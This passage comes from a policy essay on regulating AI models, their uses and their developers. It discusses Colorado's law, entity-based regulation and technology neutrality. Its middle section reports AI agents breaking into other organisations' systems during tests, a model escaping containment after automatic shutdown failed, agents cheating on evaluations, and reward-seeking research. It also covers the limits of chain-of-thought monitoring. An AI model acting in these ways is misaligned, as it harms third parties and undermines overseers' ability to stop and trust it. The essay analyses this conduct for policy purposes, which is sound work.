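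With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect. Below 0.375, the generalist earns more by carrying on as before. At 0.5 or above, the rule cannot backfire because it requires at least as much safety as the players would have reached on their own. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule on the specialist alone will backfire however the players split the revenue, as long as both get a share and costs take this form. They also solve 49,686 games in which the players invest in performance as well as safety, and find the same effect when the minimum is just below the unregulated level of safety.

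Rules on both players can do much better. In the last row of the table, safety doubles and both players earn more than without regulation. Each would have been willing to invest more if it could trust the other to do the same, and the law provides that assurance. In another example, with three specialists, a rule on the generalist alone improved safety slightly in every field, but such a rule can fail to reach the highest levels of safety.

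The game shows that badly placed rules can backfire, but not how often they do in practice. It assumes that customers pay for safety, that the regulator enforces every minimum perfectly and that nobody wants to do harm. A real developer also has many customers in unregulated fields, who give it a reason to keep its model safe. The result applies best to ordinary product safety, such as the reliability of a medical chatbot. It has little bearing on terrorists, because they would not invest in safety.

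### What became of Colorado's act

In May 2024, Colorado passed SB 24-205, one of the first broad American laws on AI. It required those who used AI in important decisions about people to take steps against discrimination. The law never took effect. The legislature postponed it from February to June 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein, and in April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to overturn it (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). On 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement.

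Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, notes that it mainly concerns notifying people, whereas the old law required action against discrimination. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the change more favourably, as a shift in focus from the technology to its real-world outcomes. This description is hard to accept because the old law already applied to uses, and preventing discrimination is more of an outcome than sending a notice.

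Sorting uses has also proved complicated. Colorado's rules cover a tool if its output has more than a trivial effect on an important decision. California's rules, which start on the same day, cover a tool only if it replaces human judgment almost entirely. If a recruiter reads a chatbot's ranking, considers the rest of the file and makes up her own mind, her employer may have duties in Colorado but none in California.

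Enforcement will probably be gentle at first. 葉 reports that individuals cannot sue under the new law, and that until 2030 violators get 60 days to correct a problem unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The attorney general's office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adapt. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that this promise does not bind the office. The comments also asked for at least twelve months after the final rules before any duties begin. Businesses that prefer regulation of uses to regulation of models may still resist state rules on use.

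## Misalignment and loss of control: hazards that rules on use do not reach

Rules on use apply only when someone uses the model. Colorado's law places duties on employers and other deployers, and criminal law requires an offender. But in the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers without anyone asking them to. Some of those models were still in development and had no customers.

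Narayanan and Kapoor call an AI system misaligned when it acts against the intent of its developer or user. Loss of control is worse, because the developer and users also cannot reliably stop or correct the system. Both are difficult for rules on use to address, because no user intends the harm and it can happen while the developer is still training the model, testing it or using it internally, before anyone puts it to a regulated use.

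### A criminal, a hospital and a laboratory

Suppose a criminal persuades a hosted model to help him break into a water utility. This is misuse, because a user wanted the harm, and the police can look for him. The law on use covers such cases, even if it often acts too late. If the developer had trained the model to refuse, the model is also misaligned in a loose sense, because it acted against the developer's intent.

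Rules on use can also deal with some unintended failures, such as an X-ray product missing tumours. A wrong reading harms nobody until a doctor relies on it, and a regulator can test the product before then.

Suppose a developer gives a model that is still in training some practice problems on a computer with no internet access. The model gets around this restriction and breaks into another company's servers to look for the answers. The intrusion happens even though there is no product and no customer has made a request. The developer's staff asked only for solutions to the problems. Laws against computer intrusion generally require intent, and it is hard to say whose intent that would be.

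Only the laboratory case is beyond the reach of rules on use. This depends more on when the harm can happen than on what goes wrong. A coding assistant that deletes a customer's files against instructions may have the same underlying fault as the model in the laboratory, but it already has a deployer, so a rule on use can apply.

### What happened inside the companies

The July break-in at Hugging Face was a real version of the laboratory case. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of it to a research model that the company never intended to release. Copies of the model, working as separate agents, were taking a cybersecurity test of 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Agents that got stuck looked for solutions outside the test and shared what they found through channels that OpenAI had not authorised. About 93% of the tasks they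 discussed there were among those 198. The attack continued even after one agent described it in its written reasoning as "arguably unauthorized".

Whether this was a loss of control depends on what it means to be unable to stop a system. Some OpenAI staff had seen agents behaving this way in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not realise how much it mattered, and testing resumed. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July. OpenAI could presumably have switched them off at any time, but it did not know it needed to until 20 July, when it connected them to the break-in.

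On 20 September another OpenAI research model, still in training, gained limited internet access and sent a question to an outside chatbot. That did little harm in itself, but the delay in stopping the model is more worrying. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that a monitoring system raised the alarm within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed. The model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

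OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) links the pause to this incident, but OpenAI had other problems at the time. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026), it announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites over the summer. The agents do not appear to have exposed any confidential information. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that the company held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, days later because its greater persistence came with too much unauthorised behaviour.

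In November OpenAI described its new arrangements in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), frontier training now runs without an internet connection, and a central control can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI concedes that, in the present state of research, it cannot rely on alignment alone to prevent harm, so it depends mainly on isolating and monitoring its research models.

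Other companies had similar incidents. In August Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system after a testing firm made a configuration error, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). Anthropic admitted that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations. By September a CBS News headline called Anthropic's latest disclosure "the fourth of its kind". OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to a Chinese news brief, 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练*. These notices probably cover incidents of very different severity, so the number is a better guide to how widespread the problem is than to how much damage it did.

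### Why a model might behave this way

During the July test, some agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had the answer to their task. They believed that the automated grader that scored their work also checked how they had found the answer. It did not, so they gained nothing from the extra intrusion.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. The model may learn to do what its developer intended, or it may learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. The two are hard to tell apart because they produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developer intended. Researchers at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, call the second reward-seeking. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues,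 2026), they tested whether training can produce it.

To separate them, the researchers made two copies of the same model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while company leaders preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced coding tasks they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise of honesty. The researchers left the grader's preference out of the prompt because a capable model might have recognised that it was being tested.

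They did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model from a single training run. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the documents did not teach it to be dishonest. It became mostly honest when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. In 14 coding evaluations of style choices, such as which quotation marks to use, later versions also tended to follow the grader's preferences over those of users or developers more often. In a separate experiment, training the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from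 33 to 86 percentage points.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but not that the result would be a catastrophe. The trend varied between evaluations, and a broken promise in a coding exercise harms nobody. The o3 versions also had no safety training, so we may learn little from them about the model that customers received. But models without finished safety training are the right ones to study for hazards inside a laboratory, because developers run them there.

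Cheating is also common in models that the public can use. Britain's AI Security Institute reports in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all its capability evaluations. It counts an action as cheating if the model takes a shortcut that the rules forbid or that lies outside the task. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from 475 runs of each model in cybersecurity tests:

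- GPT-5.4: 14.1%
- GPT-5.5: 11.4%
- GPT-5.6 Sol: 12.6%
- Claude Opus 4.7: 9.1%

The differences among the OpenAI models are small enough to be chance. CyberScoop adds that more capable models were no more likely to cheat, and that researchers suspect the cause lies in how developers train and align them. That is mildly encouraging, because developers can change their training. But a constant rate of cheating becomes more dangerous as models get better at hacking. The rates also should not be applied to ordinary use, because they come from hacking tests, which offer more opportunities to cheat than everyday requests do.

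### Is catastrophic misalignment speculative?

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss. They call a risk speculative if its true probability may be zero and further research could show whether it is. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was always going to either hit or miss, and further measurements settled which. A 10% estimate of the chance of nuclear war in the next decade is different, because it mostly reflects events that have yet to unfold, and more measurement will not settle those.

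That still seems a fair description of an AI catastrophe, but it no longer fits the behaviour that might lead to one. Since July nobody has had to speculate about whether agents will attack a company unprompted. It is still uncertain whether such behaviour could grow into something people cannot stop. Research can reduce that uncertainty only if someone can see what happens inside the companies. The definition therefore supports at least a duty to disclose, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept transparency requirements as an exception to their general preference for regulating use.

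They next argue that an unreliable system would fail long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. Suppose someone asks a robot to get paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible. If it takes this literally and ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its makers will shut it down and redesign it. Organisations routinely adopt technology by trying it on less important work first.

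OpenAI has had some success with this approach. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built to work alone for very long periods, that a limited group of staff used under monitoring. In one case the model posted results on a public website despite instructions to post them only internally. Tests before this internal deployment had missed such failures. The company withdrew the model, turned the failures into new tests, improved its monitoring and then restored limited access. When OpenAI replayed the earlier cases, the safeguards missed some misbehaviour, all of which it judged low-severity.

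However, the argument assumes that early trials are low-stakes. Inside an AI company they may not be, because a trial of a sufficiently capable model can cause the harm it was meant to reveal. Once OpenAI moves a model from research to internal deployment, staff can give it access to the internet, the company's source code and its infrastructure. Even in research, the company has set 10,000 agents to work on a single mathematics problem. The July agents broke into Hugging Face while they were still taking a test.

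Trials also work less well if a model behaves differently when it expects someone to grade it. The paperclip robot fails because it does not try to look good. A reward-seeker that correctly guesses what its graders want could pass every trial, and its record would be weak evidence of what it would do with no grader present or with one it could fool. Højmark and colleagues warn that further training may only teach such a model which behaviour is rewarded in a particular setting.

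Narayanan and Kapoor expected some deception and treat it as an engineering problem, pointing out that developers can examine the inside of a model and use other AI systems to detect deception. Current evidence mostly supports them. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes 25 cases in which agents both overreached and deceived someone. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. But no agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. METR also thinks the abilities these agents have shown fall well short of what they would need to keep a rogue copy of a model running against a determined effort to shut it down.

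That reassurance depends on developers monitoring their models and still being able to see what the models are doing. Before July, OpenAI did not monitor all its training and testing with tools. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models, which gives a company in a hurry a reason to monitor less. Much of the monitoring relies on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Research by Anthropic and others has found that this reasoning does not always reflect a model's real goals (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI says it has designed its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions there.

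Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that agents trained by reinforcement learning to pursue a single objective over a long period would be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. The July agents were both ineffective and dangerous, since they broke into another company's servers without improving their scores.

The last part of the reply, that defences outside the model work against misaligned systems as well as criminals, is largely right. A well-defended network is harder for either to enter, and better security at Hugging Face would have limited the damage. But the agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Securing hospitals and power grids does not protect the place where a company builds and stores its models, so some of the defences have to be inside the laboratory. Kapoor and Narayanan partly conceded this in September.

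### What the law covers

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, treats loss of control as a risk that developers of the most capable models should assess. Loss of control means, roughly, that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to match the Code and California's law, covers loss of control alongside cyberattacks, weapons capable of mass casualties and harmful manipulation.

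The AI Act's duties generally do not cover research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market. The Code still affects this earlier work when a developer plans to sell the model, because the developer can hardly assess it properly without looking at how it behaved in training. But a model that a company never intends to sell, such as the one behind most of the July incident, may fall outside these duties.

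California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any such assessments. The act counts a model evading its developer's control as one way a catastrophe could happen. OpenAI accordingly applies its framework to released models and "in some cases" to internal ones, where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight.

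SB 53 mainly requires companies to plan and report. It would not have forbidden the July test, and the break-in fell far short of the deaths or billion-dollar damage that count as a catastrophe under the act. A federal order is weaker still. It invites companies to show the government powerful models before public release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, so it does not obviously apply to a model that stays inside the company.

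OpenAI's written rules went further than these laws. Since April 2025, its *Preparedness Framework* has required safeguards during development for any model that reaches the framework's highest danger level, "irrespective of deployment plans". But a company can rewrite its own policy, and the July incident happened while this one was in force.

### Could a developer's own work count as a use?

Lawmakers could try to close the gap by treating a developer's internal work as a regulated use. This approach fits internal deployment fairly well. If OpenAI's staff use an unreleased model to write the company's software, OpenAI is in effect its own deployer. A law could give it much the same duties as the electricity company that connects a model to the grid.

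Enforcing such a law would be harder than enforcing a rule on hiring. A rejected applicant knows about the rejection and can complain, but nobody outside an AI company sees what its research models do, and people harmed by those models may not find out for months. TechSpot reports that Australian authorities learned only in September that an OpenAI agent had bypassed restrictions on a government health statistics site in June. A rule on internal use would therefore depend heavily on reporting duties, whistleblower protections or outside inspection.

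Training and testing are a worse fit for the idea of use. During reinforcement learning, a model may take huge numbers of actions that no person reviews, as part of how the developer builds it. Lawmakers could call this a use too, but the law would then also cover a student who trains a small model to play a video game, unless it set a threshold. A threshold based on the model's abilities or the computing power used to train it would in effect create a model-level rule, while one based on the company's size or spending would create a developer-level rule.

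## Regulating the developer instead of the model or the use

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for entity-based regulation, in which the main duties fall on the few large companies that build frontier models, whatever those companies are training or selling at the time. They would set the threshold by how much a company spends, and they put the number of such companies in the United States at five to ten. They accept that some rules on models and uses would remain.

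### Why a model is hard to regulate

SB 1047 would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations such as multiplications). Ball and Ramakrishnan think this proxy went out of date almost at once, though they don't object to proxies in general, since the law uses them all the time. In September 2024, the month of Newsom's veto, OpenAI released o1, whose improvements came largely from reinforcement learning and from using more computing power on each question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell below the threshold. Caputo (2025) also warned that rules based on the cost of pre-training would become less effective as developers found other ways to improve their models.

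Counting the operations is also difficult. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, restart a failed run from a saved copy, or let a model keep learning after release, and a statute has to specify which of these count. In *What Should Be Done* (Hyperdimensional, June 2026), Ball adds that a model's weights may one day change by the hour and differ for every user.

A legislature could make the dangerous capability itself the trigger for a company's duties, instead of using a proxy. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that if those duties begin only when a company finds that its model can break into networks, the company has a reason not to look. The capability may also emerge halfway through training, when it is hardest to measure. A law could address the incentive not to look by making the test compulsory, but it would then need another threshold to define which companies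 must test.

Some dangers do not come from any single model. A spy might steal a training method, or a disloyal employee might sabotage a company's security. A developer might also have one model that is a very capable agent but lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, and a weaker model that has it. The two together could be more dangerous than either alone.

They oppose use-level rules partly because users can neither detect nor repair misalignment that arose in training. They also think these rules burden too many people. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required impact assessments and risk plans for AI that materially affected someone's access to work. On their reading, a company that advertised a job on social media might have needed both, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

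### The comparison with banks

American law regulates medicines mainly one product at a time, but it regulates banks and insurers largely as institutions. Ball and Ramakrishnan attribute the difference to how the risk arises. What a manufacturer does after a drug leaves the factory rarely makes that drug more dangerous, whereas a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky.

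A hosted model is like the bank's product in this respect, because the developer can weaken a safety classifier or overlook a new jailbreak at any time. An open-weight model is more like the drug, so the bank analogy holds for open-weight developers only until release.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates an office for frontier AI inside the state's Department of Financial Services. According to LexBlog, a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state until it has filed a disclosure statement with that office. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that the state pass confidential safety reports to other states over a platform that financial regulators already use.

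Bank supervisors can compare a bank's capital with its loans and know roughly which figures are worrying, an advantage that an AI supervisor would lack. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* points out that there is no settled science for assessing frontier models, and that a certificate issued on one date means little for a system that keeps changing.

### From a spending test to duties

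Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one, on research and development of models meant for a wide range of intellectual tasks. The figure is illustrative, and legislators could instead count only spending on computing power, or use a hybrid in which training a single model with more than 10^26 operations brings all of a company's risky activities under the law.

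Other drafters have chosen revenue, as California did in SB 53. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft, sets the threshold at $500 million a year, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Spending seems a better way to identify frontier developers, because a laboratory that has raised billions but sells nothing could still be training the world's most capable model. Spending is also fairly easy to check. Ball argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours that companies already track their research spending carefully because it is tax-deductible.

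A company might try to avoid regulation by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. For example, $2.4 billion split equally among three subsidiaries is $800 million each, which is below the trigger. Banking law already has tests of common control that would combine the subsidiaries' spending, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such a split to be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier.

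They do not say how heavy the duties should be. The lightest law would only require a company to disclose its riskiest activities. A stricter one might also require written procedures for managing risk, a chief risk officer who reports to the board, and independent auditors for the most dangerous decisions. The strictest example they mention is the regulation of nuclear power stations, with operating licences, constant inspection and security clearances for staff. "Entity-based" describes only whom a law covers, so an entity-based law could be stricter than SB 1047.

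Disclosure rules best show how regulating the developer would work. At regular intervals, the company would report any major new capability or dangerous tendency it had found in the models it was training, storing or deploying, along with the tests it had used to look for them. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm. These duties would apply whether the company called the change a new model, an update or a new way of training. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a similar idea from Americans for Responsible Innovation, under which companies would disclose how they use AI to develop new models.

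Somebody also has to check that the company is telling the truth. In "What Should Be Done", Ball prefers private auditors with government licences, partly because they could pay technical experts far more than a public agency can. He imagines continuous, AI-assisted audits, perhaps with separate bodies for computer security, biology and the automation of AI research. The Great American AI Act draft also relies on licensed auditors. Its sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced part of it as the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September.

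### One company over a year

Suppose a company spends $3 billion a year on research. It releases a large model in February, a small one in June that codes nearly as well, and an update to the large one in November. It also makes 200 fine-tuned variants for customers, and its staff use a research system that it never sells.

A model-level rule could require tests and a public report before the release of any model above a computing threshold. A use-level rule, like Colorado's, could cover important decisions about people. A developer-level rule could require quarterly disclosure and a yearly audit.

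| Event | Model-level rule | Use-level rule | Developer-level rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model released | Tests and a report | Duties for employers and others who decide with it | Disclosure and audit |
| Small model released | Nothing, if it is below the threshold | The same duties for the same users | Disclosure and audit |
| Large model updated | Depends on whether it counts as new | No change | Disclosure, if capability or risk rises much |
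| 200 variants made | Up to 200 reports, or none | Duties for customers who, say, rank applicants | Audit of how the company makes and checks variants |
| Research system used internally | Nothing, because there is no release | Nothing | Disclosure and audit |
| Training method stolen | Nothing | Nothing | Audit of security |

The developer-level rule covers every row, but some only weakly. An auditor who studies how the company makes its variants will probably not notice that one of them ranks women below equally qualified men. The employer who uses that variant is more likely to notice. In this example, only the model-level rule guarantees that someone tests the large model before its release, since a yearly audit might come months afterward.

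The developer-level rule adds most for the research system, though disclosure alone would not be enough. OpenAI could not have disclosed the July break-in at Hugging Face before learning of it, but an auditor might have noticed the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring beforehand.

### Does this avoid restricting nearly everything?

Developers can meet most of these duties without taking any capability away from users. A company can publish its test results, guard its training methods and appoint a risk officer while millions of people keep using its models to write cover letters. The company bears the cost, though it will pass some of it on to customers in higher prices.

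That changes when a duty can stop a release. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded organization that oversees brokers under federal supervision. As the Council on Foreign Relations describes his plan, companies would submit each model up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Testing would be voluntary at first and later required for deployment in the United States. If a model failed once testing was required, the body would have to decide whether a hazard in one subject justified withholding everything else the model could do, as Lutnick had to in June.

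Spending $1 billion on research is not evidence that a company's models are dangerous, so a spending test alone can justify only fairly light precautions, such as disclosure. Deciding whether to withhold a model requires evidence about the model itself, which a spending test does not provide.

Sanctions against a company can be broader than a restriction on one model. Ball mentions, as one option, requiring the largest laboratories to hold a certificate to operate. If a regulator withdrew the certificate over a failure in one research project, customers could lose every product the company sold. His milder options include protecting certified companies from some lawsuits or requiring the government to buy only from them.

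Even so, supervision could make a bad restriction less likely. In June officials judged the Fable 5 jailbreak within about a day. An auditor who already knew how Anthropic had set its classifiers might have been able to tell them whether the bypass mattered and whether a narrower fix would be enough. Ball also wants this settled quickly because, he notes, developers earn back much of a model's cost in the few months after release, so each week of delay is expensive.

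### Small developers and cheaper capabilities

A company that spends $50 million a year does not meet the trigger, however dangerous its model is. Neither does someone who downloads an open-weight model and trains it to stop refusing requests. A large open-weight developer would have to follow the rules before release, but the rules would not bind anyone who modified the weights afterwards.

This gap will probably grow. Ball argues against computing thresholds because he expects capabilities that need enormous computing power today, including those of Mythos, to need much less in 6, 12 or 18 months. But the same trend weakens his own trigger. If the cost of developing a dangerous capability halved every year, one that cost $1 billion today would cost $125 million in three years. Lowering the trigger to match would bring in more companies each year and leave supervisors with less attention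 for each.

Definitions based on performance have a similar problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts a general-purpose model or system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. As the best models improve, older ones drop out of the definition without becoming any less dangerous.

Ball and Ramakrishnan concede most of this. They write that "we do not have any very good answer" for models behind the frontier that carry serious risks. If only a few companies built such models, a second entity-based law might cover them. Otherwise they favour heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, and doubt that strict limits on possessing models would work without close international cooperation. They still think the largest developers need supervision, because new kinds of danger are likely to appear there first. That is a good reason to start with those companies,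 but supervising them does little about a capability that has already spread.

### Do the incumbents gain?

Steele (2026) warns in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader ...* that badly designed rules could entrench a few established companies at the public's expense. One reply is that a high threshold for regulation puts the costs on those companies and exempts their smaller rivals.

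But the exemption may not last in practice. Ball expects that few large corporations would buy from an uncertified laboratory, and that such a laboratory would struggle to find insurance. A start-up below the trigger might then have to pay for an audit anyway, or lose its large corporate customers.

Incumbents could also gain by influencing the standards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signalled support for some version of private auditing, and Ball disclosed in June that he was about to join OpenAI. The companies have an interest in who does the auditing and who pays, though this doesn't make the proposal wrong. The Council on Foreign Relations compares industry-funded evaluators to the credit-rating agencies that took fees from the issuers they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. It recommends using only neutral, non-industry money to define what "safe" and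 "tested" mean, and having the companies pay for shared testing equipment.

In July, the Trump administration was considering a body like FINRA, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). A draft order to create one later stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

### Supervision that turns into paperwork

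Under Ball's plan, auditors would at first mostly check whether a company follows its own safety framework. He accepts this as a legitimate criticism, but replies that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent standard, that the leading laboratories are best placed to try, and that auditors working inside several of them could agree on better practices within a few years. This is plausible, but until then a company with a vague framework would pass more easily than one with a demanding framework. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) is generally sceptical of new AI rules and sees a similar difficulty in testing internal models before they help to build their successors, because someone has to set the criteria and decide whether a model has met them.

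Auditors also need access. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that outside evaluators currently see models at the company's discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. A supervisor with only that access would miss much of what developer-level rules are meant to cover, including the research system in the example above. A statute can guarantee access, as banking law does for bank examiners, but few people can use it well, and most of them work for the companies.

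Disclosure duties can also fail because of how they are worded. According to LawAI, OpenAI did not notify the European Union's AI Office of a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. LawAI suggests that this may be partly because of uncertainty about what the AI Act requires companies to report.

Financial regulators have the same trouble, even after decades of practice. American banks are still under supervision, but recent policies require examiners to have stronger grounds before they issue or escalate criticism of a bank, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat asked regulators to scrap the policies, warning that they could obstruct oversight of risks from AI.

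## Technology neutrality and the frontier AI laws that depart from it

Any law on frontier models or their developers has to describe AI in technical terms, and lawyers have long distrusted statutes that single out a technology. Since the 1990s many governments have preferred technology neutrality, the principle that law should regulate conduct and effects the same way whatever technology people use. Under a neutral law, someone who breaks into a water utility's network commits the same crime whether they use a frontier model or a stolen password. Frontier AI laws depart from this principle, but how far depends on the definition of neutrality.

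### What people mean by neutrality

Bert-Jaap Koops pointed out in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* (2006) that technology neutrality covers several different goals. One is to treat conduct the same online and offline, so that libel is as unlawful on a website as in a newspaper. Another is to avoid favouring one technology over its rivals, as a law would if it accepted only electronic signatures that use a particular kind of encryption. Legislators also choose neutral wording in the hope that a statute will still apply as technology changes. A law can achieve one of these goals and miss another. For example, a rule that treats all fax machines alike is of little use once people stop sending faxes.

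In *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* (2007), Chris Reed distinguished laws that are indifferent to technology from laws that are neutral only between implementations. The law of murder is indifferent because the choice of weapon does not change the crime. A law on electronic signatures singles out a technology, but it is implementation-neutral if it accepts any reliable method of signing. A statute on frontier AI cannot be indifferent to technology, but it can be implementation-neutral if it treats models with the same capabilities alike, however their developers trained them.

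### A law that lasted and a law that did not

In 1952 Congress made it a federal crime to carry out a fraud by wire, radio or television. Prosecutors now use the same statute against email scams. Although the statute names three technologies, it has remained useful because the crime is the fraud itself, and the use of those technologies mainly gives the federal government jurisdiction.

The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which Congress wrote with digital tape in mind, aged badly. It required makers of digital audio recorders to pay royalties and to build in a system that blocked copies of copies. Computers did not count as recorders because copying music was not their primary purpose, and music copying then moved to these general-purpose machines. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that the Rio, an early portable MP3 player, fell outside the act, partly because it took its music from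 a computer.

Neutral wording does not always solve this problem. Brad Greenberg, in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality* (2016), used American copyright law to argue that broad language often leaves judges to guess how Congress would have treated an invention it never considered. In 2014, for example, the Supreme Court held that Aereo, a company that assigned each subscriber a tiny television antenna, was "performing" programmes to the public, largely because its service resembled cable television.

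Paul Ohm went further in *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010), arguing that it can be useful for a law to go out of date. If a surveillance law names a technology, the police do not automatically gain new powers when people switch to another, and legislators have to reconsider the law.

Ohm's argument applies only partly to AI. An outdated surveillance law usually leaves the government with less power until the legislature acts, which protects the public from the state, but an outdated AI safety law leaves the public less protected from the hazard. A legislature that writes a technical threshold into an AI law therefore needs a dependable way to revise it.

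### What triggers the new laws

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act mainly regulated uses, and the Commission said it had tried to make the definition of AI as technology-neutral and future-proof as possible. Legislators added duties for general-purpose models during the negotiations. A company that places such a model on the European market has to document it, give information to firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. (Open-weight developers escape some of the documentation.)

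The Act adds heavier duties for models with "systemic risk". Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains that a model qualifies if evaluations show that it has "high-impact capabilities" or the Commission decides that it does. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations qualifies, though the developer can try to rebut this. Caputo expects this threshold to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because it gives regulators with few staff a clear cut-off.

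An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review. The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, so a law that started out by regulating uses took effect for models before high-risk uses.

California adopted a similar threshold through a different process. After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a working group wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which set out principles without backing any particular bill. The report emphasised empirical research and balancing benefits against risks, according to Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025). Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to those with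 annual revenue above $500 million. According to Center Forward (2026), the duties include risk assessments, safety disclosures, incident reports and whistleblower protections.

New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, which would have forbidden large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The final version drops that prohibition and closely follows California's thresholds and duties. Illinois has since passed a similar law.

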